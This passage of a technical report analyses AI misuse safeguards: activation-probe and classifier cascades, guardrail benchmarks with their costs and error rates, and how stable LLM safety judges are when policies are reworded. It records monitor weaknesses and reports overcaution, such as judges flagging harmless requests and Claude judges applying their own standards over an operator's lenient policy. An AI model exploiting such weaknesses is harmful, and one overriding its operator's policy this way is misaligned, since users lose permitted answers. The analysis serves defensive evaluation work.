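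Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting tokens in the training loss exponentially by score, so a token with an average total of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. Training then concentrates on the passage in the harmful reply that already looks suspicious and mostly ignores the opening. It also pushes down the highest scores in the harmless reply, which are the most likely false alarms. This suits a live check because a single flag stops the rest of the reply. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

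### Combining the probe with the classifier

If the probe's score passes its threshold, the program runs the Haiku classifier on the exchange and combines the two totals:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose a pharmacology student asks how a nerve agent affects the body, the probe's total is 2, and the final threshold is 0.5. If the classifier's total is −4, the final total is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which gives a score of 0.33, and the student gets an answer. If the classifier's total is 1, the final total is 1.55, which gives a score of 0.82, and the student gets a refusal.

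The probe's score still counts at this stage because the probe and the classifier make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This is probably because both classifiers are language models that process the text from scratch, while the probe uses what Claude computed as it wrote the reply.

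Combining two checks helps more when they make different errors. If each check misses 5% of bad replies, both will miss the same 5% if their errors coincide, but only 0.25% if their errors are independent. A weighted average does not capture all of that benefit, because a very low score from one check can cancel out a high score from the other. Still, the probe and the Haiku classifier together did substantially better than either alone, while pairing the Haiku classifier with the smaller language model helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, which slightly inflates the results for every pair. Combining a probe with the token classifier LettuceDetect similarly improved the detection of unsupported claims.

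The probe alone almost matched the Haiku classifier on the 7,000 exchanges but flagged more harmless scientific requests. A second stage can clear many of those requests before the user notices anything.

### Four systems compared

| System | Relative computation | Flag rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
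| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe (final system) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses by far the least compute, but it would refuse 500 in a million exchanges, compared with 360 for the earlier cascade. The extra 140 may include correct refusals, but the probe's record on scientific requests suggests that some are false alarms. The final system was the hardest of the four to break in more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, although Cunningham and colleagues caution that no defence is perfect.

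Differences in traffic may also have affected the flag rates. Cunningham and colleagues say the rates come from each system's first week in use, but they also attribute the final system's rate to a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a check scores live traffic but its verdicts don't affect users.

The final system's flag rate of 0.05% is about 32% lower than the older classifiers' live rate of 0.073%. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with a figure of 0.38% for the original classifiers. That figure comes from the 2025 announcement and is the increase in refusals with an updated version of the first prototype, measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations rather than in live use like the rates in the table. The increase amounted to 19 conversations, and Anthropic acknowledged at the time that it was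 not statistically significant.

The claimed saving in computation is better supported. Anthropic estimates that the checks add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. If the original classifiers added 23.7%, the table's figure of 3.5 works out to about 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a chatbot that takes less computation to run, because the second stage uses the same amount whichever model it protects.

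### What the first stage misses

The second stage examines only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so a cascade's detection rate can't be higher than its first stage's. Suppose 1,000 of a million exchanges are harmful, and the probe flags 55,000 exchanges, including 980 of the harmful ones. The other 20 get through however good the second stage is. If the second stage catches 90% of the 980, the cascade catches 882 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges, or 88.2%.

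The operator can reduce these losses by lowering the first threshold. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computation but does not cause a refusal, so the threshold can be much lower than for a check that acts alone. In Anthropic's system, fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges sent to the second stage end in a refusal (0.05% / 5.5%). Doubling the share sent on, from 5.5% to 11%, would raise the average computation per exchange from 0.055 to 0.11 times what the second stage uses to check one exchange, still far less than the earlier cascade used.

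The first stage also raises the base rate of harmful exchanges for the second, from 0.1% of all traffic to 1.8% of what the second stage receives in the example. That would greatly improve precision if the second stage's false-alarm rate stayed the same, but that rate will probably be higher because the remaining harmless exchanges are the ones that look most suspicious.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their program passes prompts with a probe score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. The upper threshold avoids a second check on seemingly obvious cases, but Flash then can't correct a false alarm with a high probe score. In Anthropic's design,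 the classifier can still clear any exchange the probe flags.

### COGNIT-Guard

A probe works only with the model it was trained on. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) presents a cascade that works with any chatbot, because it screens users' prompts before the chatbot receives them. The first stage runs on an ordinary processor and uses a set of decision trees to classify a prompt by its words. If the first stage's confidence is below 0.70, the prompt goes to a 322-million-parameter encoder on a Huawei AI chip. The test prompts are mainly Chinese questions about law and compliance, many of which mention crimes for legitimate reasons.

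In a live test, seven of 130 prompts went on to the encoder. The first stage took 38.91 milliseconds, sending a prompt to the chip took 28.80 and the encoder took 21.77, so the average time was

38.91 + (7 / 130) × (28.80 + 21.77) = 41.63 milliseconds

The encoder alone takes 21.77 milliseconds, which is less than the first stage meant to reduce how often it runs. The cascade saves time only if every prompt would otherwise need the same transfer to the chip, which brings the encoder's total to 50.57 milliseconds. An operator who could avoid most of the transfer time would get faster verdicts by dropping the first stage.

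Chen also tried several confidence thresholds on 635 stored prompts:

| Confidence needed to skip the encoder | Prompts sent to the encoder | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (first stage alone) | 0% | 97.17% | 2.52% |
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 97.32% | 2.52% |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 98.58% | 0.00% |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 98.58% | 0.00% |
| 1.00 (encoder for every prompt) | 100% | 98.90% | 0.42% |

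At the 0.70 threshold Chen used in the live test, the cascade sent about 53 of the stored prompts to the encoder but gave only one more correct verdict than the first stage alone. The first stage made most of its errors with high confidence, so the cascade did not send those prompts to the encoder. Sending a third of the prompts to the encoder removed all the false alarms. The live test also had no false alarms, but its 48 harmless prompts were too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

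### Probes without a second stage

A better probe might make the second stage unnecessary. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. The researchers also labelled each request, action or explanation separately, so the probe could learn to score a harmful request differently from the refusal that follows it.

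The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3. The probe reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6%, but it ran on an extra graphics processor. Anthropic's flag rate is a hundredth of that limit. Ordinary traffic would cause far fewer false alarms than these difficult sessions, but the result does not show that such a probe could safely refuse users by itself.

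Using any probe in a live service also takes some engineering, because servers process tokens from many users at once and each activation has to be matched to the right request. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software that does this matching. It lets an operator run a probe inline, where it can stop a reply, or in the background, where it can only monitor.

### Later additions and a pause

Anthropic has since added a check that runs after Claude replies. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-alarm rate of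 1%. That rate would be far too high if each flag caused a refusal, but the assessments happen too late to stop a reply. They include a priority score for human review.

Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an article in The Next Web. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that faults in the surrounding software can make even a perfect classifier useless, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end.

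In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In the quoted passage, Amodei does not specify which classifiers fell short, or whether they missed too much or flagged too much. Misuse covers more than weapons of mass destruction. If it includes hacking, harmful requests are harder to classify, because they closely resemble requests that people who defend computer systems make in their ordinary work.

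## Accuracy, delay and price compared on the same texts

Anthropic runs its classifiers only around its own models, so most operators have to choose among checks they can download or rent. Developers' own figures are hard to compare because error rates depend on the texts tested and delays depend on the computer used. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl and colleagues ran 33 checking systems from 17 developers, including 23 that checked chatbot replies, on shared sets of texts. None of the researchers works for a company that sells such checks.

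### The 1,300 questions and replies

The test for replies has 1,300 question-and-reply pairs. In 1,000 of them the reply is harmful, with 100 for each of ten kinds of harm, such as cyber attacks, self-harm, invasion of privacy and academic cheating. The other 300 are everyday questions with harmless answers.

Few public collections contain truly harmful replies, so the researchers generated their own. An uncensored Mistral model answered the harmful questions with instructions to put harm above relevance, and the harmless ones with its usual instructions. A second uncensored model, built on Llama 2, then reworded the replies sentence by sentence.

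Waibl and colleagues introduced the rewording after a suspicious result in an early test on prompts. Ministral-3b, a small general-purpose model from Mistral, detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and outperformed the other systems by a wide margin. Another Mistral model had generated some of those prompts, and the researchers suspected that ministral-3b was recognizing that model's style. After rewording, its detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed. The researchers could not repeat this check on the replies because they had no human-written ones for comparison. Ministral-3b's high detection rate on replies may therefore still be partly due to familiar style.

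The labels are also imperfect. The researchers confirmed all 300 harmless pairs by hand but reviewed only 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones. One published sample labelled harmful advises an adult on how to go unrecognised at a group-sex event. Some operators would consider this a private matter, but a check that passes such a reply is marked wrong.

A check that receives both the question and the reply could also do well on these pairs by judging the question alone, because the reply is harmful exactly when the question is. Such a check would wrongly flag refusals of harmful questions, but the test contains none.

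### Measuring delay and cost

Waibl and colleagues timed each system on one text at a time. They ran ten downloadable models on a rented H100, a data-centre graphics processor that cost $2.39 an hour, and called the other systems over the internet from a server in the United States. For most hosted models, they worked out the cost from the number of tokens and the provider's list price. For the downloadable models, the cost depends only on time:

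cost per 1,000 replies = 1,000 × seconds per reply × hourly price / 3,600

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 0.13 seconds per reply, so 1,000 replies cost 1,000 × 0.13 × $2.39 / 3,600 ≈ $0.086.

The researchers gave the general-purpose models a very short instruction to classify the text as harmful or not and to answer only 1 or 0. They turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level. Such settings greatly affect delay. Claude Haiku 4.5 took 0.66 seconds per reply in this test, but 5.9 seconds per prompt in the study of attack detection mentioned earlier.

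The short instruction also suited some models better than others. In a trial on prompts, GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with the short instruction and 89.8% with a longer one that listed the kinds of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the longer instruction, scoring 84.5% compared with 74.5%, so its published results on replies may be lower than it could achieve.

### The leaders

These are the five systems with the highest detection rates on replies. Qwen3Guard's figures use its strict reading, in which controversial replies fail.

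| Model | Kind | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Seconds per reply | Cost per 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ministral-3b | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.107 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | Specialised | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.243 |

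The detection rates differ by at most 1.8 points, or 18 of the 1,000 harmful replies. Waibl and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of the five, so the order in the table means little. The differences in delay and price are much larger, as is the gap between ministral-3b's false-alarm rate and the others'.

The same pattern holds beyond the leaders. The median detection rate is about 91% for the 14 specialised systems and 92% for the nine general ones. The median delay is 0.21 seconds for the specialised systems and nearly five times as long, 0.99 seconds, for the general ones.

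Special training for safety does not guarantee a good check, however. Google's ShieldGemma 2B took 0.04 seconds but caught only 18% of the harmful replies. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 70%. The commercial product Lakera Guard caught 94% but wrongly failed 14% of the harmless replies.

An average over ten equally common harms can also hide a weak spot. Qwen3Guard caught all the replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 84% of those in a category covering academic cheating, plagiarism and spam. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 95% of the weapons replies and 43% of those in the second category. Results for the second category would matter to a university but not to most shops. The test does not cover rules that an operator writes, so it does not show which model would catch the reply recommending the Unity Party.

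### The bill for a million replies

Take the earlier chatbot that sends 1,000,000 replies a day, of which 1,000 are bad. If the test results carried over exactly, each check would produce these results every day:

| Model | Daily bill | Bad replies missed | False alarms | 95% range for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ministral-3b | $14 | 39 | 69,000 | 46,000 to 105,000 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | $86 | 42 | 0 | 0 to 13,000 |
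| GPT-5.2 | $950 | 46 | 0 | 0 to 13,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | $107 | 54 | 2,000 | 1,000 to 19,000 |
| PolyGuard | $243 | 57 | 3,000 | 1,000 to 19,000 |

Ministral-3b is the cheapest and misses the fewest bad replies, but it would block about 69,000 acceptable ones. Its precision would be 961 / (961 + 68,900), or about 1.4%. An operator could use it to choose replies for a second check, but not as the only check before blocking them.

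GPT-5.2 costs eleven times as much as Qwen3Guard and catches no more harmful replies, but the two catch different ones. In one run of the test, GPT-5.2 caught 20 harmful replies that Qwen3Guard missed, and Qwen3Guard caught 23 that GPT-5.2 missed. An operator who ran both and blocked anything that either flagged would miss about 22 bad replies a day instead of 42. The extra $950 comes to almost $50 for each additional bad reply caught, which might be worth paying to catch advice on self-harm but not mild rudeness. A cascade would save almost nothing, because GPT-5.2 would have to check every reply that Qwen3Guard passes, which is nearly all of them.

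The cost of a check also depends on length, and the test replies are short. Ministral-3b costs $0.10 per million tokens, so $0.014 pays for roughly 140,000 tokens, or 140 tokens per check including the instruction. Checking replies of 600 tokens would cost several times as much.

Newer general models can cost even more. CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud spending, recorded a price of $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's service in August 2026. At 140 tokens per check, a million checks would cost about $1,400 for input alone. Amazon's service halves its rates for batch jobs, but those are too slow for checking replies while users wait.

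### Batching and hosting

Much of the difference in price comes from how an operator runs a model. A graphics processor spends a large part of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, but if it checks many replies together, it can fetch each weight once for the whole batch.

Waibl and colleagues also ran the downloadable models on batches of 512 texts, using an older processor that cost $1.50 an hour. The cost of checking a million replies fell from $86 to $11 for Qwen3Guard and from $243 to $3 for PolyGuard. Across the ten models, it fell by a factor of 3 to 87. Part of the saving came from the cheaper processor. The list prices of hosted models already reflect the provider's batching of requests from many customers, so the batched figures are in one way the fairer comparison.

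However, an operator can't have the $11 price and the 0.13-second delay together. A million replies a day is about 12 a second, so collecting a batch of 512 would take 44 seconds, and Qwen3Guard would then need about 14 seconds to process it. Large batches suit a nightly review of stored replies, but a live chatbot needs small ones, and its operator will pay between $11 and $86 for the computation.

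The operator also pays for a rented processor while it is idle. At 0.13 seconds each, a million replies take 36 hours of computation, so finishing them within a day requires at least two processors. Renting two H100s for the whole day costs $115, compared with $86 for the 36 hours alone. If processing replies in small batches lets one H100 handle them all in a day, the cost falls to $57.

For a small chatbot, a hosted model can therefore be cheaper. With 10,000 replies a day, GPT-5.2 would cost $9.50, while an H100 reserved for Qwen3Guard would cost $57. The two would cost the same at about 60,000 replies a day. An operator below that level could also consider the smallest Qwen3Guard, which should run on much cheaper hardware. That model caught 92.8% of the harmful replies, wrongly failed 0.7% of the harmless ones and took 0.05 seconds.

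Hosting also affects the measured delays, because the times for hosted models include network time and those for downloadable models do not. An operator running Qwen3Guard on a remote machine would have to add network time to its 0.13 seconds.

Network time explains only part of the difference in speed between specialised and general models. Even among hosted systems, the specialised ones were about three times as fast. Lakera Guard returned its verdict over the internet in 0.21 seconds, so network time probably accounts for little of GPT-5.2's 1.12 seconds.

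### Zero false alarms in 300 replies

Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.2 both passed all 300 harmless replies, but a check with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing the same. Waibl and colleagues, using a slightly stricter method, put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 1.3%. For the chatbot with a million replies a day, the daily number of false alarms could therefore be anywhere from zero to 13,000. The researchers ran the test five times, but this does not narrow the range because each run used the same 300 replies.

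Anthropic's newer check on Claude flags 0.05% of live traffic. To show with the same confidence that a check's false-alarm rate is below 0.05%, researchers would need to run it on about 6,000 harmless replies without a false alarm. An operator could collect that many replies from a live chatbot in a few minutes, but someone would have to confirm that they were harmless.

The 300 replies are also easier to classify than ordinary traffic, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline texts. They expect that including these would raise the false-alarm rates of both specialised and general models and narrow the gap between them, but they did not test this. Leaving them out probably helps Qwen3Guard's strict reading most, because that reading is most likely to raise false alarms on borderline replies. With the loose reading, Qwen3Guard's detection rate on the same replies was 88.8%.

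The ranking changes when users disguise requests to get past safety measures. General models mostly detect more of these requests than specialised detectors do, with fewer false alarms.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes another comparison on shared texts, which avoids some of these problems. The testing firm ran and timed all but one of the models on its own processors, so network time hardly affects the comparison. Its 7,232 texts include 5,083 prompts from real users of a chatbot, about 93% of them harmless. A check that passed all of those harmless prompts would very probably have a false-alarm rate below 0.07%. But the firm scored only prompts, so the results may not hold for replies. It partnered with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models tested, but says it did the analysis independently.

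### What rules and small classifiers cost

BELLS-O includes no word lists or patterns. The texts within each of its ten kinds of harm share a meaning rather than a form, and a list's score would depend mostly on who chose the words. A pattern for card numbers would miss nearly all of the 1,000 harmful replies but would still be the best check for the refund reply.

A rule costs less than any model in the table. If searching a reply takes a millisecond at most, a million replies need less than 17 minutes of an ordinary processor's time, which costs a few cents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists word filters and regular expressions as free, while its model-based content filters cost about €0.26 per 1,000 text units. A text unit holds up to 1,000 characters, so a million short replies would cost about €260. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an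 80% cut that brought the dollar price to $0.15 per 1,000 units, or $150 for the same replies. Both prices are higher than the cost of running Qwen3Guard on a fully used processor, but the operator doesn't have to run the model.

The difference in delay is just as large. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that first screens prompts by matching patterns and comparing meaning, which typically takes 11 to 15 milliseconds. If a prompt passes, a language model checks the chatbot's reply, which adds 0.9 to 1.2 seconds. When the model catches a new kind of attack, the system writes a rule for it in the background. The rule can stop similar prompts in milliseconds, so the attacks that need the slower check are mainly new ones.

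The test on replies also omitted small classifiers like Detoxify. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives an idea of what they cost, although it covers prompts that try to defeat safety measures, not replies. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of texts, took 3.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server and cost $0.17 per million prompts. A language model with 2 billion parameters, trained for the same task, took 48.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor and cost $13.54 per million. Their F1 scores were about 0.96 and 0.974, respectively.

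Those scores come from prompts similar to the training data, so the eightyfold saving is safest for operators with labelled examples from their own chatbot's traffic.

### An index run by a vendor

Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* covers more kinds of check than BELLS-O. The company's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) announced tests of more than 20 products in six categories: attacks on safety measures, personal data, abusive or harmful content, banned topics, mentions of competitors, and unsupported claims. Guardrails AI sells validators and ran the comparison itself, and Waibl and colleagues point out that its own products come first in most categories.

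Guardrails AI chose the texts, the measures and the conclusions, though this does not make its figures false. In the content category, its Toxic Language validator has an F1 score of 0.718, compared with 0.596 for Google's service and 0.512 for Microsoft's. Each score is the product's best at any threshold, so an operator who has to set a threshold in advance would probably do worse. Guardrails AI also calls the validator's precision "exceptional" and reports a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, which would mean about 34,000 false alarms a day on a million daily replies.

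The results for unsupported claims are more useful, because they show how much longer a slightly more accurate check takes. Guardrails AI's ProvenanceLLM, which uses a large language model, scored 0.766 and took about six times as long as the much smaller MiniCheck, which scored 0.752. Guardrails AI lists the delays as 4.27 and 0.69 milliseconds, but these are almost certainly seconds, since a large language model could hardly produce a result in about 4 milliseconds.

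Guardrails AI's check caught 82% of competitor mentions, while Google's and Microsoft's each missed more than half. The two rivals wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of the other texts. Guardrails AI's check wrongly flagged more, but the published summary does not give the rate. The company argues that missing a competitor's name is usually worse than having to review extra flags by hand. If a chatbot blocks flagged replies automatically, nobody reviews them, so its operator might reasonably prefer one of the rivals.

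The company's check was also the fastest, at 6.6 milliseconds compared with 61.5 for Microsoft's and 149.8 for Google's. The rivals' times probably include network delay that the company's does not, because 6.6 milliseconds is very little time to send data over the internet.

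## How stable and how well calibrated the verdicts are

A benchmark's detection rate depends on the instructions the researchers gave the model, and is sometimes measured in a single run. An operator also needs to know whether the same text gets the same verdict twice, and whether a harmless change to the instructions alters the verdict. A model's verdicts may reflect its own habits instead of the operator's policy, and its stated confidence may have little to do with how often it is right.

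### The same text twice

An LLM judge may give the same text different verdicts on different runs, whereas a word list always gives the same one. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, according to probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which verdicts changed between runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

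Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how often LLM judges change their verdicts on repeated runs at temperature zero. Four judges on Google's cloud service compared pairs of chatbot answers, and each repeated the whole test ten times. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. The changes were concentrated in close cases.

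Rounding is a likely cause of the changes between runs, though Ayyagari did not test it. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on which other customers' requests the server is processing. If "safe" and "unsafe" are almost tied, a small difference in the total can change the verdict. *Safety-Flag*, which ran open models on research computers, found almost no change between runs.

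An operator can run the judge three times and take the majority verdict. Suppose the judge passes a borderline bad reply 20% of the time. If the runs are independent, the majority verdict will pass it about 10% of the time. This triples the cost of the check and doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

### Opposite errors and swapped letters

*Safety-Flag* tests models on about 1,400 texts from seven public collections, half harmful and half harmless. The texts include users' prompts, chatbot replies, statements about social groups and descriptions of everyday actions. Each model must answer (A) to flag a text or (B) to pass it.

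| Model | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |

Llama wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless texts, while OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. Most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model included for reference, made fewer errors than Llama or OLMo but still missed almost a fifth of the harmful texts.

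*Safety-Flag* then changed the instructions for four models on three of the collections, twelve combinations in all. Rewording the instructions kept the direction of error (mostly false alarms or mostly misses) in 11 of the 12. Swapping the answer letters, so that (B) meant "flag", reversed the direction in four. On descriptions of moral and immoral actions, the swap raised OLMo's false-alarm rate from 3% to 73% and cut its miss rate from 80% to 2%. OLMo evidently tended to answer (B) whatever the letter meant.

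The size of the errors was less stable than their direction. On XSTest, the collection that includes the question about killing a Python process, rewording the instructions cut Llama's false-alarm rate from 97% to 49%. The 85% in the table therefore depends on the instructions used as well as the model.

### Rewording the policy

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether newer judges' verdicts depend on a policy's wording or on its meaning. The judges read records of AI agents' actions and labelled each record safe or unsafe under a written policy. A language model rewrote the policy in several ways, and three people checked that the rewrites kept its force, scope and exceptions. Each judge also labelled every record three times with identical instructions at temperature zero, to show how much its verdicts varied without any rewording.

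| Judge | Verdicts that differ between identical runs | Extra changes after an equivalent rewrite | Changes under a more lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The middle column excludes noise, meaning verdict changes that would have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes are noise, so without this correction it would look as sensitive to wording as Gemini. An operator who edits a policy and compares verdicts on 1,000 stored replies should also exclude noise. If GPT-5.4-mini changes 80 verdicts after the edit, about 68 of those changes may be noise.

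Moving an exception within the policy was particularly disruptive. One version might state the exception with its rule, as in "Do not recommend a party, except when quoting its slogan", while another might open with a list of exceptions and state the rule later. This change alone altered 6.4% of Haiku's verdicts, 6.6% of Gemini's and 9.1% of DeepSeek's, beyond the changes expected from noise.

In tests by Weng and colleagues, a more lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any rewrite with the same meaning, and nearly all of those changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. The judges therefore seem to react more strongly to real changes in a policy than to cosmetic ones, although Weng and colleagues conclude that the two reactions are comparable in strength. The judges clearly used the policy, but its wording added errors. The frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol showed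 no extra changes from rewording, although its verdicts still varied between identical runs.

A judge's stability with one policy may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to rewrites of the first policy, but the most sensitive when Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second.

### Twelve instructions for one judge

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge fixed and varied its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled six chatbots' replies to 400 harmful requests, using twelve different prompts. All twelve defined harm the same way, but some asked for a verdict on each claim and others for an overall verdict, and some gave the judge an expert persona.

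The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt. Most of this variation came from small differences in phrasing. Two prompts had the same structure, but the share was 13.3% with the one that called the judge an "expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% with the one that called it a "seasoned content safety specialist". The prompts also differed in other small ways, so the job title may not have caused the gap.

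Copyright requests probably account for most of the variation. They make up a quarter of the test, and the share of replies to them judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other kind of harm. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is debatable, so small differences in phrasing can change the verdict. An operator can reduce this effect by defining the borderline cases in the policy. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt was the most accurate.

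Judges were also less consistent on vague questions in a larger study of quality judgments. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings of each question, and repeated the same wording to measure noise. Beyond that noise, rewording lowered agreement by about 6 percentage points when judges decided whether a statement was correct, and by about 18 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Coherence remained the least stable task when the researchers reduced the ratings to two levels, so the number of options does not fully explain the difference.

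Subtracting the noise can also make an unstable judge seem little affected by rewording. On coherence, a Claude Haiku model agreed with itself 99.8% of the time with identical wording and 79.2% after rewording, a loss of about 21 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only about 5 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, because its agreement was already low. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude judges with less than 90% self-agreement on a task from their main averages.

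### Disagreement across kinds of harm

How much judges agree with each other depends on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess GPT-4o-mini's replies to two groups of requests. The first group contained requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire. The second contained requests about violence, self-harm and crime.

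Pairs of judges agreed on whether a reply was safe 92% of the time for the violent group and 74% of the time for the advice group. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.60 for the violent group but −0.04 for the advice group. Most judges passed nearly every reply in the advice group, so they would often have agreed by chance.

Claude Haiku 4.5 probably caused much of the disagreement. It rated most of the advice replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. Five of the fifteen pairs of judges include Haiku, so overall agreement would have been 67% if Haiku had always disagreed with the other five judges and they had always agreed with each other. The instructions didn't specify whether advice was allowed, so each judge had to apply its own standard for whether a reply was safe.

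Missing content was also hard to judge consistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the Hindi translation of one reply unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which lacked them too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that this judge was better at detecting what a reply contained than what it left out. An operator whose policy requires a disclaimer should test that rule separately, and a search for the required wording may work better than a judge.

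### The operator's policy or the model's habits

Even a clear policy may have little effect if it conflicts with a model's training. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, three of them specialised safety models, mainly on users' prompts in five languages. The judges were about as accurate with an ordinary safety policy as with no policy, so a good score under such a policy doesn't show that a judge is using it.

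The researchers then changed the definition of safety. One version allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. Another banned even neutral information on a sensitive subject, such as where to find help with self-harm. On the multilingual prompts, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did.

Two further tests suggest that the judges understood the new rules. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most judges also perfectly applied an absurd policy that banned only ball sports. The exceptions included the Claude models, which got 15% to 45% of the verdicts wrong when truly harmful prompts were acceptable under the policy.

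These results look worse than those of Weng and colleagues, whose lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts. But Weng and colleagues changed how serious a risk had to be to count and deliberately included many borderline records, whereas Alloula and colleagues asked judges to reverse standards that safety training had probably reinforced. Models had the same difficulty when they flagged trash talk that a gaming chat's rules allowed.

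An operator can check whether a model is applying a rule by reversing that rule in a test copy of the policy. If the rule against recommending parties is changed to allow it, a reply promoting the Unity Party should go from fail to pass. If it still fails, the model is probably not applying the rule. The operator could also try neutral labels, although they could make a judge easier to mislead with bad instructions.

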